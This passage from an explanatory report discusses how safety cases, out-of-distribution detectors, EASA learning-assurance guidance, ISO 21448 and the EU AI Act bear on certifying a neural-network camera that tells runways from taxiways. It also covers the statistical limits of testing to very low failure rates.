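If the network fails and the engineers add the missed pictures to its training set, it may learn those particular pictures, so passing the same test again proves little. Testing each new version on new cases only partly solves this, because with enough attempts a version may pass by chance. If a team tests ten versions, each with a true miss rate of 1%, on a fresh set of 299 cases each, the chance that at least one passes is about 40%. An auditor therefore needs to know how many versions failed before the submitted one passed.

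### How a safety case joins unlike evidence

A safety case connects kinds of evidence that have no common scale, such as a count of test cases, a mathematical proof and an expert's judgement. It does this by breaking one broad claim into narrower ones, each with its own evidence. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) describes how engineers do this for a learned component. They work out how the component could contribute to a hazard, turn those findings into requirements for the component, and gather evidence that it meets them in the specified environment.

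The broad claim for the landing system might be that it will hardly ever lead a crew to land on anything except an open runway. The table sketches an argument for this claim, using invented limits.

| Narrower claim | Evidence | How the claim could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Crews use the system only within its operational design domain (ODD): paved runways, daylight, visibility of at least 5 km | Operating rules, weather reports, flight records | Fog forms during the approach |
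| The list of 20 alternatives includes every one that matters | Expert review, airport maps, incident records | Nobody thought of one |
| The network misses under 1% of each listed alternative | 597 independent cases of each, with no misses | The test cases differ from real ones |
| The network recognises at least 99% of runways | 299 runways with no false alarms | An airport uses an unusual surface |
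| A runtime detector catches at least 90% of the network's misses | Approaches that the network got wrong | One cause defeats both |
| After an alarm, the crew climbs away safely | Trials with pilots in a flight simulator | The alarm comes too late, or crews have learned to ignore it |

#### The detector and the alarm

In this sketch the detector compares the camera's result with a map. If satellite navigation places the strip ahead where the map shows no runway, the detector raises an alarm. Because it doesn't read the network's representation, it can still work when that representation no longer distinguishes a runway from a taxiway. It won't help with a closed runway, which is still where the map shows it, so the engineers need another defence for that case, such as a current list of closures.

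The detector gets harder to test as the network improves, because the test needs examples of the network's misses. To support the 90% claim at 95% confidence, the detector has to catch 29 out of 29 misses. If the network misses 1% of taxiways, collecting 29 misses takes about 2,900 taxiways, and if it misses 0.1%, about 29,000. Testing the detector on all taxiways instead would not be enough, because it might do well on most and fail on the few that the network also gets wrong.

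If both claims hold and one approach in 1,000 heads for a taxiway, then fewer than one approach in a million heads for a taxiway that is misidentified as a runway without an alarm. If the engineers have 95% confidence in each claim, they have at least 90% confidence in both. The one-in-1,000 rate applies only to this airport's traffic.

When the alarm sounds, the crew abandons the approach and climbs away, which is safe only if they still have enough height and time. A detector with a false-alarm rate of 5% would also make crews abandon one good approach in 20 and fly it again.

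#### The step that rests on a complete list

Testing each listed alternative supports the claim that the system handles those alternatives. To conclude that it handles everything it will meet, the engineers also need the claim in the second row of the table, which no result in the other rows supports. A distribution-shift certificate can bound the average error, and Valentin and colleagues' analysis can show which features the network relies on, but neither adds a missing alternative to the list.

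Open-ended trials can at least give an upper limit for how often unlisted alternatives turn up. If observers watch 2,995 representative approaches and see nothing that should be added to the list, they can be 95% confident that fewer than one approach in 1,000 would reveal such an omission. The Good–Turing estimate gives the chance that the next observation will be of a new kind, by dividing the number of kinds seen exactly once by the number of observations. If four kinds of confusing strip each appear once in 10,000 approaches, the chance that the next approach brings a new kind is about four in 10,000. Both methods depend on observers recognising new alternatives.

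### Out-of-distribution detection through a system's life

Hodge and colleagues separate the ODD from the part of it that a model has learned. Their example is a traffic-sign reader for European cars, which can go wrong in three places:

- A Chinese sign lies outside the ODD.
- A rare European sign lies inside the ODD, but the training set has too few pictures of it.
- Another European sign has enough pictures, but the model still failed to learn it.

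They use "OOD detection" broadly enough to cover all three. A detector that compares inputs with the training data has a good chance of flagging the Chinese sign and some chance of flagging the rare one. The third sign was in the training data, so the detector will probably accept it, just as it would accept a familiar taxiway.

Hodge and colleagues therefore see a use for OOD detection at several stages of development as well as in the finished system. A project can make it a condition for accepting the software. They also want independent testers to verify the model before deployment.

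The monitor needs an *update strategy*, a plan for responding to its alarms after deployment. When the landing system's monitor raises an alarm, the crew first climbs away. Engineers then examine the recording to find out whether the alarm was false, whether the aircraft had left the ODD, or whether it had met an alternative missing from the list. They add test cases for any new alternative. Hodge and colleagues count this work as part of the safety case, which has to stay valid while the system is in use.

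### What European aviation guidance requires

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has published the most detailed official guidance. Its March 2024 concept paper covers networks that no longer learn after approval and that assist people or work under their supervision. The central idea is *learning assurance*, which means evidence about how the developer chose the data, trained the model and verified it. This evidence is needed because nobody programmed the model's behaviour line by line.

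#### The ODD as a set of ranges

EASA distinguishes the operating conditions of the whole system from the operational design domain (ODD) of its learned part. Developers define the ODD by parameters and ranges, including sensor properties such as brightness, contrast and blur. One range may depend on another, so a system might accept low light only at short distances. If the model performs well enough in only some of the conditions in which the aircraft flies, developers can limit the ODD to those conditions. Experts then have to review whether the parameters and ranges are correct and complete.

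That review doesn't guarantee a complete list of alternatives. A picture of a taxiway can have brightness, contrast, blur, distance and weather all within their permitted ranges, although the right answer has changed. EASA does tell developers to pay attention to edge cases and novelties, and to establish how the learned part can fail and how to detect each failure. Reporting a taxiway as a runway is one such failure, but developers will include it only if somebody thinks of it.

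#### Monitoring inputs, outputs and the situation

EASA wants the system to monitor, while it runs, whether its inputs stay within the operational design domain (ODD), whether its outputs stay within the expected performance, and whether its confidence is high enough. It acknowledges that monitoring the limits of the ODD is much harder for images than for a few sensor readings, and suggests out-of-distribution detectors as one option. Judging by the benchmark evidence, such a detector could catch a blocked lens but still accept most taxiways.

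EASA's guidance gives limited support to Valentin and colleagues' reading that it also calls for a monitor of the network's internal *situation representation*. EASA uses the term for the machine equivalent of a pilot's awareness of the aircraft, its surroundings and its crew. The objective to build such a representation applies to systems that share decisions with people, and it doesn't mention a network's features. A camera that only advises the crew would fall into a lower category. Monitoring the features may still be a good way to support a safety case, but EASA may not yet require it.

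#### From error rates to failure probabilities

When a safety assessment needs numbers, EASA wants the performance figures to give a cautious estimate of how often each failure will occur. One method it describes takes the error on the training data and adds a margin for how much worse the model may do on new data. EASA warns that these errors are averages and tells developers to look for regions of the operational design domain where errors are unusually high. It also says that linking probabilities from machine learning to safety analysis is difficult and needs further work.

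Developers also have to record data in service to check that the design assumptions still hold. For the landing system, these assumptions would include how often aircraft line up with taxiways. The public record in the school-bus and Tesla cases lacked this kind of number.

Werner (2026), in *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation*, points out that EASA's guidance doesn't specify the tools or processes for meeting its objectives. SAE International and EUROCAE (2025), which write technical standards for aviation, were aiming to publish joint guidelines on machine learning in June 2026.

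#### Proposals from 2025 and 2026

In November 2025 EASA published NPA 2025-07, a proposal to turn its guidance into detailed specifications. According to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*, the proposal was open for comment for three months and was the first step of a longer rulemaking task. EASA plans a second proposal to apply the specifications to each area of aviation.

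In June 2026, EASA (2026) released a proposed new issue of the concept paper that adds reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error, and operations with no person present. Comments were due by 12 August. Having no person present affects the safety case because the last row of the table relied on a crew to respond to the alarm. Without a crew, the system has to choose a safe response itself, and the engineers have to test that choice too.

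In a paper for a conference of aviation authorities in September 2026, EASA (2026) suggested asking developers, among other things, what the system should not be used for and whether the validation covers normal, abnormal and edge-case conditions. An authority could then ask for the list of alternatives and the number of independent cases of each.

### Known and unknown hazards on the road

The road vehicle standard ISO 21448 (2022) covers hazards that arise even though no part has broken. The usual causes are a function that isn't good enough for some situation, or a person who misuses it in a foreseeable way. Waymo's cars driving in closed freeway lanes are an example of the first cause, because the sensors and computers could all have been working as designed.

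The standard sorts scenarios by whether the developer knows about them and whether they are hazardous. Developers have to evaluate the known hazardous scenarios and reduce their risk, for example by improving the software or restricting where it operates. They also have to search for unknown hazardous scenarios and then argue that the remaining risk is acceptable. Under the standard, an incomplete list of hazardous scenarios is therefore normal. A named failure condition counts as a known hazardous scenario, and finding a new one moves it from the unknown group to the known group.

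Test driving can put a limit on the unknown group. If hazardous events occur at a steady average rate and none occurs in a distance d, the rate is below about 3/d at 95% confidence. Cruise estimated that its dangerous collision would occur once in 10 million to 100 million miles. Showing that such an event is rarer than once in 10 million miles takes about 30 million miles without one, and showing that it is rarer than once in 100 million takes about 300 million.

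This kind of evidence has an advantage over tests of named conditions, because a single distance driven is enough to estimate an upper limit on the combined rate of all unknown hazards. But the distance count may have to restart after a software release such as Waymo's in August 2025.

### The EU AI Act

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires "high-risk" systems to maintain an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their lifecycle. Providers must declare the accuracy in the instructions for use. The systems must also be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies, including those in their surroundings, which providers can achieve with backups or fail-safe plans.

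The article sets no maximum miss rate and doesn't require a separate figure for each failure condition. A provider could truthfully declare 99.9% accuracy for a network that always reports "runway", although a regulator might well find the network's robustness inadequate. Article 9 is more useful because it requires providers to test against metrics and probability thresholds that they have defined beforehand, so a provider could commit itself to a miss rate for each named alternative.

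The EU postponed these duties in an amendment that entered into force on 27 July 2026, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The start date moved from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as hiring, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by EU safety law.

Article 15 doesn't apply directly to aircraft. Article 108 changes the EU's main aviation law so that new aviation rules must take the Act's requirements for high-risk systems into account. NPA 2025-07 is EASA's response to those requirements. The binding duty for a landing camera will therefore come from aviation rules that the EU has yet to adopt.

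### Whether the evidence can reach 10⁻⁹

The design target for large passenger aircraft is a probability of catastrophic failure of at most 10⁻⁹ (one in a billion) per flight hour. According to Valentin and colleagues, actual fatal accident rates are within a factor of 10 to 100 of that figure.

Testing alone can't demonstrate a failure rate below one per billion flight hours. At 95% confidence, that would take about three billion flight hours without a failure. Airlines make roughly 40 million flights a year. If those flights last two hours on average, the whole world's fleet would have to fly with the system for about 37 years, with no change to the software.

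Two papers from 1993 made this argument about ordinary software. Butler and Finelli concluded in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* that no practical amount of testing could establish such rates. Redundant versions of a program didn't solve the problem, because nobody could show that they failed independently. Littlewood and Strigini added in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* that prior knowledge rarely makes up for the lack of test evidence. Someone who knew nothing about a system beforehand and has seen it run for 10,000 hours without failing should give it only about an even chance of surviving another 10,000. An engineer could justify believing in a failure rate of 10⁻⁹ after such a test only by having had very strong grounds for believing it already.

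Defenders of certification can reply that aviation has never relied on testing alone. The main standard for aircraft software, DO-178C, states that tests cannot show the absence of errors. Developers also write precise requirements, trace each part of the program back to them, and review the work at every stage. Aircraft with software approved this way have a very good record, so it would be inconsistent to demand three billion hours of testing only from neural networks. Learning assurance is meant to give networks comparable scrutiny.

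But that scrutiny depends on people understanding the parts. Engineers can't trace a weight in a network to a requirement as they can a line of code. Measures of test coverage are also much less useful, because the network runs all its code on almost any picture. The good record of conventional software is therefore weak evidence that a similar process will work for networks.

A second reply is that the target applies to the failure of an aircraft function, and a network can be a small part of that function. Suppose one approach in 1,000 heads for a taxiway, the network misses 1% of these, the detector misses 10% of those the network missed, and a check by the crew or another instrument fails once in 1,000. If the failures are independent, the probability of an undetected taxiway approach is 10⁻³ × 10⁻² × 10⁻¹ × 10⁻³ = 10⁻⁹ per approach, and each factor is large enough to test.

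The weak point is the assumption that the defences fail independently, as it was for Butler and Finelli. If one taxiway approach in 10,000 happens in conditions that defeat all three defences, such as thick haze together with faulty navigation signals, the rate is at least 10⁻⁷, a hundred times the target. Testing each defence separately wouldn't reveal this. EASA tells developers to check that supposedly independent parts have uncorrelated errors. However, ruling out a shared failure in one case in 10,000 takes about 30,000 cases in which all the defences operate together. An unlisted alternative also defeats all three defences if none of them was designed for it.

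For now, EASA avoids relying on such an argument for the most critical functions. Aviation assigns software and hardware to levels from A to E by how severe the effects of an error could be, with A the most severe. Under the 2024 guidance, EASA will at first accept no learned component that includes items at level A or B, and will reconsider when it has more experience. This would rule out a landing network whose error could by itself cause a crash, but one that gives crews an extra check on their other instruments could qualify.
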